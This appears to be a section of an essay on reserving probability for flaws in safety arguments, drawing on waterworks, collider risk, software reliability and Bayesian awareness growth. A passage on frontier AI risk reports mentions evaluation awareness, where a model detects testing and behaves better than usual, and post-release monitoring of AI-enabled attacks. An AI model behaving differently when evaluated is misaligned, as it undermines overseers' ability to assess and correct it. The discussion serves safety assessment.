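If the set of probabilities is wide, an AI system may have no permissible action. Suppose the permitted risk is one in 10,000 and the verifier uses the contamination model with ε set to one in 1,000. The upper probability of harm then exceeds the limit for raising the chlorine dose, lowering it, leaving it alone and shutting the works down. The waterworks has to do one of these things, and the verifier's limit does not help it choose.

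One response is to count only the harm that the AI adds. Dalrymple gives an example of a specification that limits the probability of harm to someone who would have been safe if the AI had done nothing. If a driver poisons the tank and the controller has no influence on it, people would have drunk the poison anyway, so this harm does not count against the controller. This is a fairer way to judge the controller, but it does not make the water safer.

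It also does not lower the bound by itself, because an arbitrary R includes worlds in which the controller's action causes a disaster that inaction would have avoided. The upper probability of added harm is therefore still at least ε. A smaller figure requires an argument that most unrepresented events would happen whether or not the AI acted. That is plausible for a controller that only adjusts a valve, but much less so for one that orders chemicals, hires drivers or negotiates with suppliers.

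Facts about the site can narrow the set more convincingly than a general assumption about ε. If only Adams, Brown, Clark and one other person can unlock the inlets, the query no longer includes the other 999 people and the upper probability returns to about 0.13. At Lowermoor, where a common key fitted every lock, the engineers would have needed to know who had a copy.

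## Reserving probability for a flawed safety argument

Facts about a site can rule out particular routes to harm, but the safety argument that uses them may still contain a mistake. An assessor can allow for this by setting aside a reserve probability for the chance that the model or the argument is wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) showed that for very small risks, the reserve can matter far more than the calculated figure.

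### The probability of an unsound argument

Let X be a catastrophe, and let A be the statement that the argument in a safety report is sound. The report's authors can calculate only the probability of X given A. An argument can allow for errors in some of its parts, for example by proving the same point twice, but it takes a further argument to estimate the chance that the whole thing is wrong. The total probability is

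P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, we think a catastrophe is unlikely, with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The total probability of catastrophe is then 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or just over one in a million, which is a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed.

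The total would be almost the same if the report had given the catastrophe a probability of zero, because the first term is negligible either way. If the report had given 10%, the same two allowances would lower the total only to 9.99%.

The formula has the same form as the earlier one for a region U outside the model. However, "not A" covers more than unrepresented events, since an argument can also fail because of a wrong parameter or an arithmetic error.

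### Theory, model and calculation

To make P(A) easier to estimate, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations:

P(A) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations are correct)

A theory is "adequate" if it is good enough for the purpose, even if it is false. Newton's mechanics, for example, is false in some situations but works well for predicting the paths of most asteroids.

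NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error because one piece of software used imperial units and another required metric ones. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test illustrates a model failure. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because their model left out the decay of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. They understood the theory of such decays but had not applied it to lithium-7.

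Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but the theory behind his estimate was flawed. He calculated the age from the rate at which the planet loses heat and left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered.

An unrepresented event is usually a model failure. Ord and colleagues count how much a description covers as part of the model, such as whether to include other planets when calculating an asteroid's path. The wrong delivery at the waterworks was a model failure, since chemists understand what aluminium sulphate does to water. An event that the science of the day has no concepts for is a theory failure. The dividing line moves as science advances, so Kelvin's omission of radioactivity was a theory failure, but the same omission by a geologist today would be a model failure.

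Suppose the theory of a safety case has a 99.99% chance of being adequate, its model a 99% chance, and its calculations a 99.9% chance of being correct. The argument then has a 1.11% chance of being flawed. A machine-checked proof from a verifier might remove almost all doubt about the calculations, but the chance of a flaw would fall only to 1.01%.

### The collider cases

Ord and colleagues applied their method to particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One worry about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) was that it could create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might absorb ordinary atoms until they had converted the whole planet. Physicists pointed out that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all over the universe and the stars have survived. An influential 1999 analysis used this argument to put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation.

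That analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The calculated risk would then exceed the risk from a flawed analysis only if the probability of disaster given a flaw were below about 1 in 1.5 million.

In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark, who later co-authored the proposal for provably safe systems, noticed that the argument wrongly treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. Nobody is left to observe a destroyed planet, so observers would find that their own planet had survived even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and concluded that the risk was below 10⁻¹² per year. By then the collider had been running for five years on the basis of the flawed report.

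For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, where the main worry was black holes, the safety report gave no probability. Ord and colleagues therefore worked backwards from the number of expected deaths that people might accept. The world population was 6.5 billion, so a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, which they chose purely as an illustration, requires

P(X given not A) × P(not A) ≤ 1,000 / 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

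The probability of disaster given a flaw in the safety argument would have to be below 0.15% if the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and below 0.015% if that chance was 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume such low values without a substantial argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

The history of that argument suggests that a reserve was appropriate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) recounts that physicists gave an assurance in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that the LHC might. A 2003 report from CERN, which runs the collider, then relied on Hawking radiation, a process that should make small black holes evaporate. A pioneer of the theory questioned it in 2004, and CERN commissioned new work that did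 not depend on Hawking radiation alone. The conclusion that the collider was safe stayed the same while the reasons for it changed, which could mean that it was well supported or that its defenders were committed to it.

The LHC has since operated without destroying the Earth. This is only weak evidence about the size of the reserve, because even if the total risk had been 1 in 1,000, there would probably have been no disaster.

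### An allowance for every step

The same reasoning applies to an AI system that could do comparable harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the human species. A safety argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed would meet that limit only if the probability of disaster given a flaw were below 1 in 10,000.

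Guaranteed safe AI has its own version of the reserve, the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues. The earlier example had one step per day and an ε of one in a million. A controller that acts once a second takes about 31.5 million steps per year. With the same ε, the guaranteed probability of a safe year falls to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is too low to be useful. To keep the year's allowance at one in a million, ε has to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

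Engineers relying only on error-free steps would need about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ of them to be 99% confident of such a rate. At one step per second, that would take 4.6 million years.

The claim that the model has at most a one in a million chance of failing during the year needs the same justification whether it is stated as a yearly figure or as about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ for each one-second step. The yearly figure seems better for a safety case because it is easier to compare with experience. An engineer may have some idea how often something unforeseen happens at a waterworks in a year, but has no intuition for a probability of 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

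### How much confidence a bound needs

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have studied a closely related problem. When the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England was being licensed in the early 1990s, its emergency shutdown software was supposed to fail at most 1 in 10,000 times it was needed. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup, and the regulators accepted this.

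Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, examined the reasoning that seemed to be in use at one stage: we are fairly confident of 10⁻⁴, so we can claim 10⁻³ and treat it as the true figure. Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that the probability of failure is at most y, and will say nothing more. In the worst case consistent with this, the probability of failure is exactly y if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

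y × (1 − x) + 1 × x = x + y − xy

This is the formula of Ord and colleagues with disaster certain whenever the argument is flawed, and the contamination model gives the same arithmetic.

To support a claim of 10⁻³ from a bound of 10⁻⁴, the expert needs x to be about 0.0009, or 99.91% confidence in the bound. An expert who is 99% confident of 10⁻⁵ can claim only about 10⁻², even though 10⁻³ may feel natural. At the waterworks, 99% confidence in the bound of one in a million also supports a claim of only about 1 in 100. Bishop and colleagues call the rule very conservative and doubt that it is useful in practice by itself.

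A record of successful operation helps a great deal. The table shows what an expert can claim after starting with 99% confidence that the probability of failure is at most 0.0005. In the last column, the expert also starts with 90% confidence that the software has no faults.

| Demands without a failure | Claim from 99% confidence alone | Claim with a 90% chance of no faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 | 0.0100 |
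| 1 | 0.0030 | 0.0026 |
| 10 | 0.00085 | 0.00040 |
| 50 | 0.00057 | 0.00012 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00003 |

The first few successes make the most difference because they rule out the worst case, software that always fails. In the middle column, the claim never falls below 0.0005 because the expert has not said how likely smaller values are.

These results assume that the demands are representative of later use and that someone notices every failure. An unrepresented event can violate both assumptions. The waterworks' clean record comes from before the new haulier arrived, and a contaminated delivery that leaves every reading normal would be recorded as a success. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, a 2025 paper on a later version of the method, acknowledges that the method can be only as conservative as the assessor's beliefs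 and observations allow.

Bishop and colleagues also warn against extending their bound to many demands by raising the chance of surviving one demand to a power. If x is 1 in 1,000 and y is one in a million, the bound for a single demand is about 0.001, and applying it separately to 1,000 demands gives a 37% chance of surviving them all. But the doubt is about the expert, who is either right about all the demands or wrong about all of them, so the chance of survival is at least 0.999 × (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.8%.

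The per-step formula for AI can be too pessimistic for the same reason. If the doubt is about whether the modeller left something out, an assessor should count it once, not at every step, and then consider separately how often the omitted thing would cause harm. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, base a theory of software certification on this kind of one-off doubt. A program with a 99% chance of having no faults has at least a 99% chance of handling any number of demands without failure.

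### Objections to the method

Some people worry that a reserve would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to such a disaster, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two possibilities cancel out. This reply works only when we are equally ignorant about acting and not acting. It would not cover a new type of collider, or an AI system that searches for new ways to influence the world, because the reserve for acting is then larger than the reserve for not acting, which is a reason for caution.

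Price considers a similar objection, that a large enough imagined disaster could block any project, however improbable the disaster is. He grants that the objection is reasonable and says that any practical answer has to depend on the expertise of the people raising the concern. He adds that it is not very relevant to advanced AI, where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. That last point is about AI in general, though, and a developer whose safety case puts the probability of disaster at one in a billion still has to decide how much probability it is reasonable to reserve for a flaw in the argument.

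The argument for keeping a reserve could also be flawed, so the method applies to itself. Ord and colleagues accept this and work through a pessimistic case. If there is a 90% chance that readers should accept the reported 10⁻⁹ without adjustment, and a 10% chance that the adjusted 10⁻⁶ is right, the overall figure is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁷. Even this much doubt about the method makes the estimate only about ten times lower than 10⁻⁶.

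This reply is correct, but it considers only the possibility that the reserve is too large. Suppose there is a 90% chance that 10⁻⁶ is right and a 10% chance that the true figure is 10⁻³. The average is about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher than 10⁻⁶. Someone could then question the 10%, then the answer to that question, and so on.

The reserve is still meaningful despite the regress, since an assessor can average over all the values that seem plausible to get a single number. But nobody can use the safety argument to prove that this number is right, because the number is the probability that the argument itself is flawed. At some level the assessor has to rely on judgement, or on evidence about how often similar arguments have failed.

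Doubt about a safety argument raises the estimated risk above the reported figure only if catastrophe is more likely when the argument is flawed than when it is sound. For an arbitrary event, doubt could just as easily lower the estimate, but when the reported figure is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues point out that when an argument claims a disaster is nearly certain, doubt about the argument lowers the probability.

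Finding a flaw in a safety argument can still lead to a lower risk estimate, as it did when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument for RHIC. But their lower estimate came from repairing the argument, which someone who only suspects a flaw can't count on doing.

### Independent arguments and shared omissions

An assessor can shrink the reserve by finding a second argument for the same conclusion. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, both fail with a probability of one in a million. The 2008 paper on black holes at the LHC used three arguments in this way:

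- Several different physical theories imply that small black holes would decay quickly.
- If they didn't decay, they would have to lose their electric charge rapidly to be dangerous in the way that critics feared, and known physics suggests that this would not happen.
- If they did both, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see.

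The third argument adds the most because it depends on observing stars and not on the theory of how black holes decay.

Suppose the waterworks also has two arguments, a fault tree and a computer simulation from another company, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Both teams started from the same list of variables. If half of each argument's chance of being flawed comes from something missing from that list, the probability that both are flawed is about 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the 1 in a million for independent arguments. A third argument based on the same list would leave the reserve at about 1 in 2,000, whereas three independent arguments would reduce it to 1 in a billion.

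Giving the work to different people does not guarantee independence either. Johnson reports that one of the LHC's magnet units exploded during a test in 2007 because of a design error that four engineering reviews had missed. About half of the world's particle physicists use CERN for their research, and all five members of the group that assessed the collider's safety came from CERN's theory division. They may well have been right, but they would have tended to share assumptions.

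The problem is likely to be worse for AI systems that check each other. Dalrymple and colleagues mention using several different models to detect malicious inputs, but models trained on much the same data will probably miss some of the same inputs.

A good second argument therefore does not depend on the first one's ontology. An engineer could pair a verifier's bound with a count of poisonings at similar waterworks, which includes those from causes nobody listed, or with a physical limit on how much of a chemical the site can hold. Ord and colleagues also recommend a "red" team that opposes the team writing the assessment and tries to show that a risk exists. The red team is most useful for finding omissions if its members can choose their own variables.

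### Which figure to report

Johnson argues that a very small calculated probability becomes virtually meaningless when the chance of an error in the calculation is far larger, and he would rather courts used qualitative reasoning. This goes a little too far, because the calculated figure still helps engineers compare two designs within the same model. It is also reproducible, and an auditor can trace it to measured failure rates.

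People deciding whether to run the system need the adjusted figure, because they bear the whole risk, not just the part the model represents. But if they see only the adjusted figure, they cannot tell how much of it comes from data and how much from judgement. Engineers would also have little reason to improve the system, because the reserve would hide most of any improvement.

The in-model bound and the reserve are best reported separately. The waterworks could report an in-model bound of 1 in a million per year, a reserve of 1 in 10,000 for failures of the model or argument, and a total of at most about 1 in 10,000. It should also say who chose the reserve and why. A regulator who thinks 1 in 1,000 is more realistic can then change the reserve without redoing the rest of the analysis.

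Showing the two parts also reveals disagreements. Price recounts that before the *Challenger* space shuttle exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers estimated about 1 in 100. Anyone who saw only the managers' figure would not have known that the engineers thought the risk was a thousand times higher.

Engineering standards provide little guidance on this. Bishop and colleagues observe that IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, doesn't specify how confident an assessor should be in its probability levels. British regulators already expect risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. In a study group on nuclear safety, someone proposed a companion rule that assessors should be "as confident as reasonably practicable", but nobody had taken it up when Bishop and colleagues wrote.

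### Safety cases and risk reports for frontier AI

Developers of the most advanced AI systems have begun to write safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The most direct attempt to quantify the reliability of such an argument is *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025). It separates the probability in a claim from confidence in the argument for it, much as a forecaster can predict sunshine and add that such forecasts are right 95% of the time.

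They examined a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, which argues that people would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the AI offline within seven days. The conclusion depends on seven components all being true. The total doubt is at most the sum of the doubts about each component, whether or not the components are independent, so 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each component. With made-up but more ordinary confidence levels of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three main claims, adding up the doubts gave a confidence of zero, and multiplying the probabilities gave about 20%.

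Even 95% confidence would leave a 5% chance that this one part fails. For the total doubt to be one in a million, the doubt about each of the seven components could be at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether any realistic method could reach the confidence that catastrophic harms would require. They also note that developers may propose to watch for new kinds of attack after release because nobody can list them in advance, but assessing the risk that the monitoring fails requires knowing what it might miss.

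Published risk reports state their main conclusions in words. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of the model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 called this risk "very low but not negligible". Neither headline conclusion comes with a separate probability that the argument is flawed. A reader therefore can't tell whether "very low" describes the risk if the argument is sound or the total risk, including a reserve for a flawed argument.

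Outside reviewers have come closer to discussing a reserve, though they too gave no numbers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said that one disagreement with the pilot report had slightly reduced its confidence in the conclusion (METR 2025). When it reviewed the later report, METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments (METR 2026). These two judgements are compatible because, in the terms of the formula, METR may have thought that the argument was fairly likely to have a flaw but that a catastrophe was unlikely even if it did.

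METR was confident partly because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. As in the table of failure-free demands, such a record is good evidence against frequent failures but much weaker evidence against failures that are rare or occur only in circumstances that have not yet arisen.

In a summary of its review, METR (2026) said its main disagreement concerned the risk that evaluation awareness had weakened the results of the alignment assessment. Evaluation awareness means that a model detects that it is being tested. If it then behaves better than usual, the tests do not represent its behavior in later use, and running more of them would not reduce the doubt about that behavior.

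Axios reported in *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) that much of Anthropic's confidence in Opus 4.6 rested on its continuity with earlier models. Similarity to a model that has caused no catastrophe is relevant evidence. However, if the tests of both models leave out the same kind of behaviour, the earlier results are not an independent argument for safety.

A report's scope also affects how large a reserve it needs. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers events only up to 15 July and excludes cyberattacks from its core threat models, according to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). To estimate the total risk on the day of publication, a reader has to add probability for the weeks after 15 July, for cyberattacks, and for the chance that the argument about the remaining threats is wrong.

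## Catch-all hypotheses and revising beliefs when new possibilities appear

An assessor who reserves some probability for the model being flawed can assign it to a catch-all hypothesis, the hypothesis that none of the others is true. For the two pumps, the hypotheses would be separate faults, a shared cable and "something else". Including "something else" ensures that one of them is true, which justifies making their probabilities add up to 1.

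Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, quote the physicist Pierre Duhem's warning about considering too few hypotheses. In geometry, disproving one of two contradictory statements proves the other. Duhem asked in 1906 whether the same was true of physics, where people had argued over whether light consists of particles or waves, though it might be something else. Rathmanner and Hutter hold that universal induction needs no catch-all because the class of hypotheses it considers already contains every reasonable one, although no computer can search that class in full.

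### A hypothesis that makes no predictions

The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed the catch-all hypothesis in 1970 as a way for Bayesian scientists to stay open-minded, and he advised against giving it a numerical prior. Even with a prior, the catch-all makes Bayes' rule hard to apply to new data, because the rule requires the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and "something else" doesn't specify one.

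Suppose the engineers assign a probability of 0.45 to separate faults, 0.45 to the shared cable and 0.10 to the catch-all. Then both pumps stop on the same day. The probability of this was 0.0004 under separate faults and 0.02 under the shared cable. To apply Bayes' rule, the engineers also need its probability under the catch-all, which they have to invent.

| Invented probability that both stop, under the catch-all | Separate faults | Shared cable | Catch-all |
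|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 98% | 0% |
| 0.0102 | 2% | 88% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 1% | 26% | 73% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 8% | 92% |

Each of these figures is defensible. Averaging the figures for the other two hypotheses gives 0.0102, which leaves the catch-all's probability unchanged. Treating the four outcomes as equally likely gives 0.25. But the engineers have to choose the figure, since the catch-all doesn't imply one, and their choice can put its probability anywhere from 0% to 92%. Only the odds between the shared cable and separate faults stay the same in every row, at 50 to 1.

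In 1992, the philosopher John Earman compared the catch-all to a well of probability. When scientists think of a new theory, they "shave off" some of the catch-all's probability for it and leave the probabilities of the older theories unchanged. Earman was dissatisfied with this, partly because later theories would start with smaller and smaller probabilities. If the catch-all starts at 10% and each new theory takes half of what remains, the tenth new theory starts at about 0.01%. He also thought shaving off was a poor description of scientific revolutions, which bring in radically new theories.

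The shrinking shares are a particular problem for a safety reserve, because engineers who had been surprised ten times would have the smallest reserve even though their experience suggests they should expect more surprises.

### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn developed the catch-all into a formal method called open-minded Bayesianism, which has three versions. They treat a hypothesis as a set of probability distributions over all the evidence anyone might collect, and the catch-all as the set of all distributions that no existing theory produces.

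The "vocal" version writes symbols for the numbers nobody knows. The catch-all has a prior of τ (tau), somewhere between 0 and 1, and gives the evidence a probability of x. The listed hypotheses share the remaining 1 − τ. If the two pump theories start out equal, the probability of the shared cable after both pumps stop is

0.01(1 − τ) / (0.0102(1 − τ) + τx)

Nobody can put a number on this or on any other probability in the calculation. The unknowns cancel only when we compare two listed hypotheses, which again gives odds of 50 to 1.

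The "silent" version leaves out τ and x and states every probability on the condition that one of the listed hypotheses is true. The shared cable then has a probability of 98%. An ordinary Bayesian would do the same arithmetic but leave out the condition.

Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend a hybrid in which people use the silent version until someone proposes a new hypothesis. They then switch to the vocal version, divide the catch-all into the new hypothesis and a smaller catch-all, and decide what prior the new hypothesis should have had at the start. After working out how the existing evidence affects the new hypothesis, they return to the silent version.

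In their example, a food inspector visiting a restaurant assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen is clean and a 20% chance if it is dirty. She tests five dishes and all five are positive. This result has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ for a clean kitchen and 0.00032 for a dirty one, so if she initially thought the two equally likely, she is now almost certain that the kitchen is dirty. But even a dirty kitchen would rarely produce five positives, which makes her wonder whether the test strips are contaminated. Contaminated strips would always give five positives, so if she gives all three hypotheses the same prior, contaminated strips are now 3,125 times as likely as a dirty kitchen.

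Philosophers had long struggled to explain this kind of inference. Under Bayes' rule, evidence that someone has already taken into account cannot change their beliefs again, yet scientists often count old evidence in favour of a new theory. The hybrid version allows this because the inspector reconsiders her starting point. But her conclusion depends heavily on the prior she chooses. If she gave contaminated strips a prior of 1 in 1,000, the odds against a dirty kitchen would be only about 6 to 1.

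Reusing old evidence also has a drawback. An ordinary Bayesian who gives the true hypothesis a positive prior can normally expect to eventually make the same predictions as someone who knows the truth. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method lacks this guarantee.

The danger is that someone can always invent another false hypothesis that fits the past perfectly. After every stoppage, for example, someone could propose that the pumps were bound to stop on exactly the dates they did. The paper's revised method restores a version of the guarantee by giving new hypotheses no credit for fitting old data. The food inspector would then need new evidence, such as a positive test on a dish she knows to be safe, before she could favour the hypothesis that her strips are contaminated.

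### What the open-minded catch-all leaves out

For the waterworks, the silent version gives the in-model bound p together with its main assumption, that one of the listed theories is true. The vocal version gives (1 − τ)p + τh, where h is the probability of harm under the catch-all. This is the earlier formula for the region U with τ in place of u, so without a limit on τ the only guaranteed upper bound is again 1.

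Wenmackers and Romeijn answer Earman's worry about shrinking shares by never giving τ a value. They suggest that a humble person could think of τ as extremely close to 1, which would always leave plenty of probability for new theories. They acknowledge that the worry returns once someone chooses a number. Leaving τ unspecified is reasonable in philosophy of science, where comparing theories is often enough. But a safety case needs at least an upper limit on τ, so the worry applies to it in full.

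The method also keeps the space of possible evidence fixed. Its catch-all contains every distribution over the four pump outcomes, including distributions from theories nobody has thought of, so it can cover a missing theory, such as one in which the sensors share a damp housing. It cannot cover a burst pipe, because no distribution over running and stopped pumps describes one. Wenmackers and Romeijn say that changes to the space of evidence are generally more radical than new theories, and leave them for later research.

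A modeller can add "something else happens" to the outcomes, as in the earlier calculation with the region U. But Basieva, Pothos and colleagues (2017) point out in *Quantum probability updating from zero prior (by-passing Cromwell's rule)* that reserving some belief for improbable things does not create a new option. The Moon may contain minerals that do not exist on Earth, and reserving some probability for this does not help anyone describe one.

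Basieva and colleagues propose replacing Bayes' rule with the mathematics of quantum mechanics, which they use purely as a model of human judgement. Suppose a detective suspects only two people. The model represents the detective's belief as an arrow and each possible culprit as a direction at right angles to the others. New evidence can turn the arrow towards a third person, whose probability might jump from zero to one half. In an experiment about a fictional jewel theft, participants went from zero to high confidence in a suspect in a single step in 20% of cases. This is evidence that people don't follow Cromwell's rule, but the participants had a complete list of suspects from the start. The quantum model also needs a direction for the third suspect before the arrow can turn that way, so it can raise a probability from zero but can't add a possibility that was left out.

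### Keeping the old ratios

Awareness growth means coming to consider a possibility for the first time. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed "reverse Bayesianism", a rule for revising beliefs when this happens that keeps the ratios between the old probabilities fixed.

Suppose the engineers find that their water is acidic and consider only two causes. They give a fault in the lime-dosing plant a probability of 0.9 and a faulty sensor 0.1. Then someone realizes that a driver may have filled the wrong tank, and they decide to give this 0.05. They split the remaining 0.95 between the old causes in the same 9 to 1 ratio, so the lime fault gets 0.855 and the sensor 0.095.

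Philosophers call this an expansion, because the new cause is an alternative to all the old ones. A refinement instead divides an old possibility into more specific ones. If the engineers learn that the lime plant can fail through a blocked pipe or an empty hopper, they divide its probability of 0.9 between those two causes and leave the sensor's probability at 0.1.

The rule is appealing because merely thinking of a wrong delivery seems to give no reason to revise how likely lime faults are relative to sensor faults. The later *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) generalizes the theory so that a discovery can also rule out some of the old possibilities.

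The engineers chose the new cause's probability of 0.05 themselves. If they had chosen 0.5, the old causes would get 0.45 and 0.05, which follows the rule equally well. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) notes that reverse Bayesianism does not fully determine the new probabilities, and proposes an extra assumption to narrow them down.

### The other tenant and the other tails

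Sometimes it isn't clear which ratios to keep. *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) gives two examples that look formally the same but need different answers.

In the first, a guest is staying in a flat with a tenant named Bob and his landlord. The guest hears singing in the shower and thinks it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. The guest then realizes there may be another tenant. The natural change is to keep Bob and the landlord equally likely, for example at 0.4 each, and give the other tenant 0.2. The probability that a tenant is singing then rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

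In the other example, someone is about to toss a fair coin and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. They then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The probability of heads should stay at 0.5, and the lion and Stonehenge should share the other 0.5.

In both cases, a person starts with two equally likely possibilities and discovers another way for one of them to come true. The rule fails in both if we apply it to every pair of old statements. "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" were equally probable before the discovery, so they would have to stay equal, and the other tenant would get zero. Stonehenge would get zero for the same reason. Mahtani considers a narrower rule, which keeps the ratio between two statements' probabilities only if the new possibility is not evidence for one over the other. This rule gives the right answer for the singing, but it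 would keep heads and the lion equally probable, so heads would fall below 0.5 if Stonehenge got any probability.

The difference matters when engineers add an omitted hazard to a risk estimate. Suppose they put the yearly risk of poisoning at two in a million from equipment faults and one in a million from human error, and the only human error they list is an operator setting a valve wrongly. An inspector then mentions wrong deliveries. If the human-error figure came from counting every poisoning that people had caused at similar works, it already includes wrong deliveries. The engineers should divide it between the two errors, as with the coin, and the total stays at three in a million. If they calculated the figure from how often operators set valves wrongly, wrong deliveries are an additional risk, as with the tenant, and the total goes up. The list of hazards is the same in both cases,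 so the engineers have to check where the figure came from.

Mahtani concludes that people can have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. A guest who has just arrived at what looks like shared accommodation would be mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while an old friend who has often stayed in the flat would be astonished. Neither had thought of another tenant, so their different reactions must come from something they already believed.

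This suggests that an assessor could learn something about a newly noticed hazard by asking experienced staff how surprised they would be if it happened. The method doesn't work for hazards nobody has noticed, because the assessor has to name the hazard to ask the question.

### Whether there is a general rule

Becoming aware of a possibility can also change how people interpret what they already know. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe someone who sees their partner entering their best friend's house on an evening when the partner claimed to be working late, and becomes convinced that the two are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Then someone points out that they might be planning a surprise birthday party. Awareness of this possibility lowers the ratio of the probability of an affair to the probability of a warm friendship.

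They give a similar example of a refinement. A filmgoer wonders whether a foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, then realizes that the difficulty of the language will matter too. The cinema's owner is rather simple-minded, so the language is probably easy. The filmgoer associates easy language with thrillers, and so now thinks a thriller is more likely than before.

A defender of fixed ratios could split each example into two events: the person first becomes aware of a possibility, which leaves the ratios unchanged, and then learns something from it. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial because nothing happens that would explain the extra learning. They conclude that fixed ratios are defensible in the limited settings the rule was designed for, but that there is no general rule for which beliefs to leave unchanged. In their model, someone whose awareness grows replaces the whole set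 of possibilities with a new one, which can change how all the old statements relate to each other.

De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that ordinary Bayesianism can handle awareness growth and that catch-alls are not defective, though many believe they are. On this view, awareness growth is always a refinement, in which people learn to make finer distinctions. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani's examples by separating the change in what someone is aware of from the change in their probabilities. Roussos argues that we need a theory of the change in awareness before we can judge any rule for changing the probabilities. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, judges that philosophers still lack a satisfactory account of how beliefs should change.

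I find the counterexamples convincing as a warning about safety cases. An engineer who discovers an omitted hazard should not simply scale down the old figures to make room for it, because the discovery may cast doubt on particular estimates. For instance, if deliveries sometimes go into the wrong tank, an operator may have recorded some past poisonings as overdoses, and the estimated overdose rate would then be too high.

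### A weaker rule for unforeseen evidence

*Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) proposes extended Bayesianism, a rule that allows some ratios to change. It covers cases where someone becomes aware of a possibility and learns something about it at the same time.

A patient has one of three diseases, A, B or C, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The doctor then explains that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that the test results rule out C2. The patient had never considered the variants. Under extended Bayesianism, the patient must be able to reach the new beliefs in two steps:

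1. Extend the old probabilities to the new possibilities without changing any of the old ones. For example, C1 and C2 might get 1/8 each.
2. Apply Bayes' rule to the new evidence. Ruling out C2 leaves 7/8, so A rises to 4/7, B to 2/7, and C1 ends at 1/7.

The odds of A against B stay at 2 to 1, because the evidence contradicts no part of either disease. The odds of A against C double to 4 to 1, because the evidence contradicts part of C. The rule doesn't specify how the patient divides C's probability. If the patient had assigned almost all of it to C2, the probability of A would have ended near 2/3.

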